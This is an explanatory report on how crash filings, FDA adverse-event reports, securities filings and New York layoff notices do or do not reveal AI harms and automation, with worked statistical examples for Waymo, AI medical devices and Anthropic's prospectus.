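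The annual filing is better known for its count of *disengagements*, the times when the automation switched off because it had failed or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies have reported them since the mid-2010s, and for years journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. In the filings for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had a better rate than Waymo. Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or roughly one every 18,000 miles, while Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or roughly one every 13,000.

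That ranking was nearly worthless. Baidu's figure was based on only six events, so the true figure could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. The companies also drove on different roads, and a team testing in busy city centres would need to take over more often than one on quiet streets. Each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. The incentive was a worse problem, because a test driver who waited a little longer before intervening would improve the company's score while making the test more dangerous. In 2020, Waymo and Cruise publicly rejected the figure as a measure of safety.

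Disengagements also provide no information about cars with no driver to take over, and the testing reports leave out the miles a company drives in its commercial service. In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement report with reports on specific system failures, hard braking, vehicles stuck in the road and miles driven. Hard braking is a better measure because sensors can record it the same way in every car. Counts of system failures would still depend partly on how each company's engineers classify them.

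The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services that carry paying passengers, collects quarterly reports on their trips and miles. Elsewhere, researchers depend on what companies choose to publish. Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo with human drivers because the other operators released little or no mileage data.

### Working out Waymo's injury rate

Waymo publishes the largest analysis of this kind and updates it regularly. The edition that runs through June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crashes come from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA. About 182 of them involved an injury to someone, so the rate is:

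182 ÷ 271.3 = 0.67 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had about 182, or 82% fewer. It had roughly 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. They then raised the figure because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%.

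Geography can matter much more, as the figures for San Francisco show.

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's analysis, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo's own crash rate against the IIHS benchmark | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% lower |

The two human benchmarks differ by a factor of more than five. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from differences in where people drove. Teoh and colleagues used data from the whole urban area around San Francisco without weighting it towards the streets robotaxis use. The comparison in the last row is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police, while the 1.27 includes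 only police-reported crashes. A careless analyst could easily make this comparison by taking one number from each source.

The crash rate for a robotaxi fleet such as Waymo's counts the fleet's own vehicles, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, not the number of crashes. In 2022, American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look about 70% worse relative to humans than they are.

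Waymo's benchmark also changes between editions, so the percentage reduction can change even if the robotaxis' crash rate stays the same. An earlier version put the benchmark at 3.97 overall and 7.91 in San Francisco. In the early years, small numbers of crashes caused larger swings in the robotaxis' rate. In Waymo's first comparison based on the federal reports, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, well below the present 0.67. But that rate came from about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, far too few to conclude that the cars have become more dangerous.

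Waymo writes that companies must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. But read literally, the order as amended in 2025 no longer requires a report if another vehicle hits the robotaxi, the damage is under $1,000 and the injured person does not go to hospital. Few injury crashes are likely to be that minor, and Waymo may well report them anyway.

### What the independent study found

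Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles with about 900,000 crash involvements of human drivers over 222 billion miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49. The largest difference was in rear-ending another car, which Waymo's vehicles did 91% less often.

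The results varied by city. In Phoenix, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but in San Francisco the gap was only 35%, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse, by 3%. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it is very weak evidence.

The researchers made no correction for crashes that people fail to report, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Both choices make Waymo look worse, so the result is good evidence that its cars crash less often than the average driver on similar streets. It isn't evidence about other companies. The average is also a lenient standard, because it includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones.

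Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from carrying fewer people. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. The resulting reduction in injuries may benefit the public, but it does not come from better driving, and that benefit could disappear if robotaxis add traffic.

The IIHS study used independent methods but relied on Waymo for its mileage data. Anyone can check Waymo's crash counts, because the company publishes a list linking each crash it counted to NHTSA's report number. The miles are harder to verify, and overstating them would lower every crash rate. About 55% of the miles in Waymo's 2026 analysis were in California, where the state's filings might help verify them. Teoh and colleagues want a national requirement to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless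 miles separated. They also want the file to mark the most complete record of each crash and use standard codes for damage. NHTSA received 14 comments on renewing the order in 2026, many proposing changes, but decided to leave it unchanged.

### The freeway incidents of November 2026

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo vehicles drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Around the same time, another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering construction zones. Similar incidents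 on May 18 had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Five of its 13 service areas had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The suspension was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

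Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that no collision occurred. If so, the federal order did not require a report on any of these events, because it applies only to physical impacts. Behaviour that California's regulator considered dangerous enough to justify a ban would therefore be missing from the country's main dataset on automated vehicles. The incidents also don't contradict Waymo's 82% figure, which compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways.

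Collisions give a late warning of this kind of fault because a closed lane is usually empty when a car enters it. The same error can kill a road worker when one is present. Counting every entry into a closed lane would have revealed the pattern well before counting crashes could.

The same gap affects emergency services. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said that companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for five minutes may do more harm than one that dents a bumper, but only the collision can require a report. The order explicitly preserves NHTSA's power to investigate events that are not crashes, but the agency has to learn about them some other way, such as from fire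 departments, police or videos that bystanders post online.

A trigger for reporting near misses would need to be as easy to recognise as an impact. Entering a closed road would work, as would blocking an emergency vehicle or stopping in traffic for more than a set number of minutes. "Unsafe driving" would be too vague, because every company would interpret it differently, as happened with disengagements. California has adopted one such trigger. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. That record will depend on whether an officer is present. At the federal level, NHTSA plans a rule on assessing automated driving that would identify metrics for predicting and tracking safety outcomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda.

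## Adverse-event reports for AI medical devices

Unlike the federal crash order, American medical-device rules require reports of some near misses. A manufacturer must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a malfunction that hurt no one if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year and publishes most of them, but few concern AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 AI-related reports for 2010 to 2023, and those contain little information about how well the AI worked.

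### Who reports to the FDA

The duties differ for manufacturers, importers and *user facilities*, which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics. The table follows the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline after becoming aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
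| Manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Reportable malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
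| User facility | Malfunction | Nobody | No duty |

The duty to report applies when information "reasonably suggests" that a device may have contributed to harm, even without proof that the device was at fault. But a physician's office does not count as a user facility, so a family doctor whose software misreads a test has no duty to report. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports the FDA receives, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. MedTech Dive describes a study of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, in which 71% arrived on time and 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the company learned of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a sudden rise in one month's count may only mean that one company has cleared its backlog.

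The public can search the reports in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). As in the federal crash file, one event can have several records. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files* page, a death has three records if a hospital, an importer and a manufacturer all report it. One record can also cover many events, because the FDA lets some manufacturers summarise malfunctions in a quarterly report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these summary reports for all kinds of devices. About 11% of the reports wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

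The FDA is replacing MAUDE, but the change is behind schedule. On March 11, 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates, and said that AEMS would replace MAUDE in May. In late July, the agency still said on its download page that device reports would become available in AEMS during 2026, and the MAUDE search page was still running. The FDA does not appear to have announced the switch since.

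*Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that AEMS leaves companies' reporting duties unchanged. AEMS should make the data easier to use, with reports going back to 1986 and built-in charts. However, the FDA is dropping some of the codes that companies use to describe events, which could interrupt a time series based on those codes.

### Linking reports to AI devices

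MAUDE has no field that shows whether a device uses AI, so researchers have to start from a separate FDA list of AI-enabled devices. The list had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. About 96% had reached the market through the *510(k)* route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA warns in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that the list is not comprehensive and leaves out newly authorised devices until the agency has published a summary of its decision.

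FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* explains that each entry gives the device's name, company, medical specialty, decision date, submission number and product code. MAUDE also has fields for the submission number and product code, so a researcher can download both datasets and match them. The submission number is the better key because it identifies a particular clearance. The three-letter product code identifies only a type of device, which can include products without AI. If the manufacturer left the submission number blank, the researcher has to use the product code or search by device name.

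A match shows only that the report concerns a device containing AI. The fault could still be a cracked screen or a flat battery, and the researcher has to read the written description to find out.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 adverse-event reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. The reports fell under 20 product codes, and two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes had 319, mostly about misidentifications, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app, had 275, mainly about incorrect readings. The other devices had only 349 reports between them, so most of the 823 must have had none.

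The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of adverse-event reports for AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. In its table, however, the top four product codes account for 82% of the AI device reports, which contradicts the first figure. Reports for AI devices are certainly concentrated, but the evidence that they are more concentrated than reports for other devices is weak.

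The researchers warn against treating the two products as unusually bad. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, or more people may use them, and MAUDE does not record how many people use each product.

About 91% of the AI reports described malfunctions, 9% injuries and 0.2% deaths. The deaths were of two people who had used the Dario monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not to blame. A hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis and later had serious chest pain. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert. Sorting by event type would therefore rank these failures below the two deaths, even though the deaths were apparently unrelated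 to the device.

Much of the context was missing too.

| Field | Missing in AI reports | Missing in all device reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, because the counts printed beside it come to 65%. Locations are probably missing because that field is in the part of the form for hospitals and importers, while manufacturers file nearly all the reports. Two products supply most of the sample, so the other gaps may also be due more to how two companies fill in forms than to AI. The missing context is still a serious loss, because the same software can perform well in one hospital and badly in another.

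A newer study suggests that MAUDE has no reports for most AI devices with known problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, and 29 of those had no MAUDE report. For 22 of the 29, the researchers also found no safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. Of all 903 devices, only 52 (5.8%) had any MAUDE report, close to the 5.2% that *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found for devices cleared up to July 2023.

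A recall without a report does not prove that the company broke the law, because it may have found the fault before anything reportable happened. Ren and colleagues also matched records by company and device name, which can miss some matches. Devices with a MAUDE report were recalled more often (14 of 52, or 27%) than devices without one (29 of 851, or 3.4%), although some of those reports may have followed the recall. The most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, ahead of software faults and wrong outputs.

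Of the 903 devices, 552 were eligible for summary malfunction reports, so the counting errors Kenner describes could also affect AI devices.

### Why the form fits AI poorly

Regulators designed device reporting for hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a single broken part is evidence of a fault, but a single wrong answer from an AI device often is not. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that case alone can't show whether the software malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but any one of the 70 healthy patients could still be among the 20% expected to be healthy.

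Adverse-event reports alone are also not enough to determine whether software works worse for one group of patients. MAUDE has fields for age, sex, race and ethnicity, but they describe only the patients in reported events. Finding a disparity would require results for correctly diagnosed patients too.

Performance can also *drift*, or change after a device goes on sale, because conditions around it change. The mix of patients may shift, or the link between a patient's characteristics and the disease may differ from that in the training data. For example, a triage tool tested on ordinary hospital patients could do badly in intensive care. The reporting rules cover drift only when it contributes to an adverse event or amounts to a reportable malfunction.

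Some failures don't appear in adverse-event reports. For example, doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer would normally report that.

Even when someone reports an AI device's wrong output, the standard problem codes don't distinguish it from other faults, such as a faulty glucose meter. In the FDA's counts by problem code, updated on October 20, 2026, "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" had the most reports, with 250,506, while "Computer Software Problem" had 10,231. A tumour missed by an AI device could be reported under either code.

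### A scanner upgrade

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to look for tumours on scans. Each year, 100 of its patients have a tumour the software should find, and it misses 10 of them. The hospital then upgrades its scanner, which slightly changes how the images look, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 12%. These numbers are invented.

After the upgrade, the hospital would expect 12 misses a year instead of 10. Chance typically moves that number by about three in either direction, so nobody could see the change in the hospital's own figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, the hospital would need data on about 3,800 tumours from before the upgrade and as many from after it, which would take 38 years each.

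The people involved would each see only part of the problem:

- **The radiologist** may spot the tumour anyway, in which case no one comes to harm. If the radiologist misses it too, the tumour may come to light a year later, and colleagues may well put it down to a difficult scan.
- **The patient** learns that the diagnosis came late, but may not know that software read the scan.
- **The hospital's technical staff** know about the upgrade. They would probably check the quality of the images, not the software's error rate.
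- **The scanner's manufacturer** knows what it changed, but possibly not which AI software its customers use.
- **The software's manufacturer** has the best chance. If 50 such hospitals made the same upgrade, it could detect the change with about nine months of data from before and after. But it would need to know about the upgrade and find out which patients turned out to have cancer, and hospitals may not share either.

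Probably nobody has to report anything at first. The hospital has no duty to report malfunctions. If it suspected that the software had contributed to a serious injury, such as a cancer that became untreatable during the delay, it would have 10 working days to tell the manufacturer, which would then have 30 days to tell the FDA. But someone would first have to connect a late diagnosis with the software, which misses some tumours even when it works as intended.

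The manufacturer might also have to report a malfunction if it discovered the pattern itself, but it could argue that software with a 12% miss rate was still performing as intended, especially if the manufacturer had never promised a particular rate. It would have five working days to report if it decided that hospitals needed an urgent fix to prevent substantial harm. By then, the upgrade would be causing about 100 extra missed tumours a year across the 50 hospitals, and MAUDE might contain a single malfunction report. The EU AI Act would not add reports of these injuries, because it leaves injuries from medical devices to the device authorities.

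### Proposals and the cost of reporting

The easiest improvement would be to add a few fields to the report form. A "uses AI" checkbox would spare researchers the matching exercise, and a software version field would help them see whether problems began with an update. Babic and colleagues want categories that suit the technology and better checks for missing and incorrect entries. They also want independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before a report is submitted. This would improve the data, but it would conflict with the short reporting deadlines unless the investigation followed an initial report.

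New fields in adverse-event reports would not reveal drift, since they are filled in only after somebody has noticed an event. To detect drift, Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports. A manufacturer would tell the FDA if it had significantly changed the training data or if the conditions in which customers use the device had changed substantially. It would also submit a performance update, with results for different groups of patients and checks on whether similar patients get similar answers.

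The main objection is the burden of reporting. The FDA could manage the number of filings, since four a year for each of 1,614 devices would be 6,456, or about 0.3% of the device reports it already receives. But the work behind each filing would be expensive. To measure misses, a company has to learn what happened to patients months later, so hospitals would have to collect and share the outcomes. A small company with ten customers would struggle to do this, and its quarterly figures would mostly reflect chance, as the scanner example suggests. Babic and colleagues themselves worry that reporting ordinary malfunctions already burdens makers of AI devices with work of limited value.

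These burdens are a much stronger argument against the performance update than against the notice of changed conditions. A manufacturer could report a scanner upgrade without following any patients, and the FDA would then know where to look for a fall in performance. However, the word "substantially" makes the notice requirement vague. Babic and colleagues accept this and would rather companies report too much than too little. Companies also can't report changes they don't know about, so hospitals would probably have to be required to tell their suppliers.

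Performance reports would also need a baseline, and good baselines are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial. Three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

Another proposal would replace some of this reporting with a label, similar to the nutrition panel on food, that describes the patients whose data the company used to train and test the software. A hospital could use the label to check whether its own patients differ from that group, but not to detect a later decline in the software's performance.

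The FDA has not adopted periodic reporting for AI devices in general. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to monitor them after they go on sale. It also plans to mark devices that use language models on its AI list, which would at least let researchers separate them from older image-reading software.

### Health advice from general chatbots

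The FDA regulates only some of the AI that people use for health, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot normally falls outside the definition, even if millions of people ask it about their health. If someone with chest pain follows its advice to stay at home and dies, its developer has no duty to file a device report, whereas the same advice from an app that the FDA regulates as a device could require one within 30 days.

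MAUDE could therefore show no change even if people moved from regulated apps to general chatbots and bad advice caused more harm. The FDA must report on the risks and benefits of some software that the law does not define as a device, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and some that support doctors' decisions. It asked the public to submit evidence on patient safety for the 2026 edition of that report by August 13, but the comments are voluntary, so they cannot be used to count injuries.

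## Securities filings and layoff notices

Legislators wrote American securities and layoff-notice laws before today's AI existed, to protect investors and to give workers time to prepare for layoffs. Filings and notices under these laws now also provide information missing from the incident reports described so far, such as how much of a developer's own code its models write and whether employers attribute job losses to automation.

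### What companies have to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose *material* information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It files its disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. Three kinds of document are the most useful for following AI.

| Document | When the company files it | What it can reveal about AI |
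| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus (part of Form S-1) | Before it first sells shares to the public | How the business works, its finances and its risks |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | 60 to 90 days after its financial year ends, depending on its size | Risks, revenue and number of employees |
| Notice of a cyber incident (Form 8-K) | Within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the attack |

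Materiality depends on the size of the company. A company with $20 million in annual revenue would almost certainly have to disclose an AI system's mistake that cost it $10 million, while one with $100 billion in revenue could probably leave it out. Harm to other people is material only if it threatens the company's own business, for instance through a lawsuit or lost customers.

The cyber notice most resembles an incident report, but the form has no field for whether an AI agent carried out the attack. The four-day deadline starts when the company decides the incident is material, which may be well after the attack. Privately held companies have no duty to file the notice, so Hugging Face, which is private, did not have to file one for the breach of July 2026.

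### Anthropic's code-share figure

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. In it, the company disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

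Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a "contribution". It could be a line of code, a single edit or a set of changes. The prospectus also does not state how much of Claude's code is used without human corrections. Anthropic calculates the figure from internal records, so outsiders can't recalculate it under a different definition.

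The missing definition affects what the two figures imply about engineers. Suppose both count lines of code, and that an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024. The same engineer would now be responsible for 4,500 a day. If Claude wrote 90% of them, the engineer would still write 450, four and a half times as many as in 2024. If Claude wrote 99%, the engineer would write only 45, less than half the 2024 number. "More than 90%" could mean either, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's engineers write more code by hand than they used to or much less.

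Claude's share of the code also differs from its share of the work. Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its output, which takes time but may add no lines of code. In September, Anthropic voluntarily published a broader measure. According to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), Claude was performing 26% of the tasks involved in developing new models, up from practically none in February. Someone who used the 90% figure to measure how far Anthropic had automated its research would overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

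Financial figures in the same prospectus are easier to interpret because accounting rules define them. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of items on its books (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). No such rules exist for code contributions. The SEC doesn't require developers to publish a code share, so Anthropic could change the measure in its next filing or drop it, and a rival could publish one that counts something else.

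The prospectus also offers some evidence of how much people use Claude. Revenue rose about 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But revenue is an imperfect denominator because prices change. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic reported that customers' cost per task was 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A customer who switched models and kept spending the same amount could therefore complete about two thirds more tasks (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67) without changing Anthropic's revenue.

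Business users who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers spent more than $100,000. Use therefore seems very uneven, and a total for all customers would hide this.

The most important disclosure for monitoring advanced AI may be a forecast. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, refers to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. The policy defines a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it might reach that threshold imminently, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future rather than current models.

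Anthropic added that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened. This also seriously limits outsiders, who depend on the same data and receive them later. Even so, securities law has made public the kind of information about internal AI use that developers submit to Cal OES in confidential summaries under California's SB 53.

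### Why more risk warnings may not mean more risk

Companies list the main risks to their business in a section of their annual reports, and researchers can search thousands of these sections for mentions of AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Disclosure seems to have risen even faster among large companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

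Some of this rise must be real, because many more companies used AI in 2025 than in 2020. But companies also have reasons to copy each other's warnings. Adding a paragraph takes little effort, and omitting a risk that later materialises can lead to a lawsuit. Removing an old warning is riskier than keeping it, so the count will tend to rise even without any increase in danger.

Analysts can separate risk from copied wording by counting only the warnings that name a particular system, event or cost. The numbers below are invented.

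| 100 companies | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention any AI risk | 10 | 70 |
| Describe a specific system, event or cost | 6 | 12 |

Mentions rise sevenfold here, but specific warnings only double. A researcher could also compare each warning with the company's text from the previous year and with its competitors' text, since near-identical paragraphs are unlikely to contain new information.

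The real disclosures look closer to the copied kind. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many were generic and gave little detail on what companies were doing about the risks. The increase is good evidence that lawyers now consider AI a standard topic for annual reports, but weak evidence that AI became ten times as dangerous to business between 2020 and 2024. The share of companies mentioning AI will also become less informative as it approaches 100%, because a company that already mentions AI can't be counted again when its risk grows.

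Counting mentions also gives very different warnings the same weight. A retailer's warning that its chatbot might frustrate customers would count as much as Anthropic's warning to potential investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, as reported in La Nación's *Anthropic advierte en su formulario de salida a la Bolsa* (2026).

A dramatic warning does not prove that a filing is candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate and argues that Anthropic plays down the danger considerably. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal business as it can, even though its core business plan is "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A prospectus has to both disclose risks and sell shares, which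 probably explains much of the contrast.

### Penalties for false AI claims

The SEC does not certify that a prospectus is true. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. Readers rely instead on the threat of penalties and lawsuits against companies that mislead investors.

The SEC has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed, including in its SEC filings, to use clients' data in AI-driven investing when it had no such capability. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company, had misled investors about a product that took drive-through orders. Presto claimed the product eliminated the need for human order-takers,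 but humans had to help with the vast majority of orders.

These cases should make specific claims in filings more reliable than the same claims in an advertisement. If Claude had written only 40% of Anthropic's code, the company would be taking a large legal risk by stating 90%. Enforcement deters vague claims much less, since a company that leaves "contribution" undefined can defend a wider range of numbers. It also targets exaggeration more than omission, so a company that quietly replaces staff with software may never tell investors if it considers the financial effect immaterial.

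### New York's question about automation

Employers' layoff notices might fill that gap. Under New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state must warn workers and officials 90 days before a mass layoff or closure. A layoff generally counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 employees regardless of their share. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the state law as stricter than the federal WARN Act.

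Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that New York's layoff notices would cover AI. The aim was to give the state's Department of Labor data on how technology affects workers, according to Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it is then asked on a second screen whether the cause was AI or another technology, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

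None of the more than 160 companies that had filed New York layoff notices by the end of January 2026 had ticked the box, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported the same result in May. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated it on December 3 but covered only the year after the change, so it is unclear whether any employer has ticked the box since the spring.

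The other published details rarely help. On November 30, 2026, the Department of Labor posted two notices from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges covering 888 workers. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges layoffs in New York* (2026), which republishes the state's data, lists the site, the number of workers and the start date. It lists the reason for the larger notice, which covers 731 workers, as "Other".

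### Why nobody ticked the box

The simplest explanation is that automation caused few or none of these layoffs. In their notices, employers gave reasons such as economic conditions, bankruptcy, lost contracts, relocation and the sale of the business. If every employer answered accurately and automation had contributed to layoffs at 2% of companies, the chance of finding no ticks among 160 would be about 4%. At 1%, it would be 20%. Finding no ticks is therefore consistent with automation playing a very small role, but not with it playing a large role that employers reported honestly.

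Employers' public announcements suggest that AI plays a larger role in job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 for November 2026, up from 43,994 in October. Giella reports that employers have cited AI for 142,393 cuts so far in 2026, or 21% of the year's total, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025.

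These figures don't directly contradict New York's. Challenger counts job cuts nationwide, and a few very large employers could account for most of those attributed to AI. New York's first year of data also fell mostly in 2025, when employers cited AI much less often. Still, it would be surprising if none of the companies that filed in New York had cut jobs because of automation while employers elsewhere were announcing tens of thousands of such cuts.

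Employers may not know whether automation contributed to a layoff. A company might adopt an AI system, lose a major client and reorganise a department in the same year. A WIRED article quoted in Briefly says companies can take decades to reorganise fully around a new technology, which makes layoffs hard to trace back to it. New York made this harder by changing its form without changing the law behind it. National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they have to answer the question, what counts as automation, and whether AI has to be the only cause. The word "contributed" suggests that it doesn't, but the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

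Employers also have a reason to leave the box empty even when they know the answer. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes software for managing layoffs, telling Bloomberg that publicly blaming AI carries "real reputational risk". Shareholders, however, may welcome automation as a way to cut costs. Companies may therefore overstate AI's role in announcements to shareholders and understate it in notices, so the true figure could easily lie between Challenger's 21% and New York's zero.

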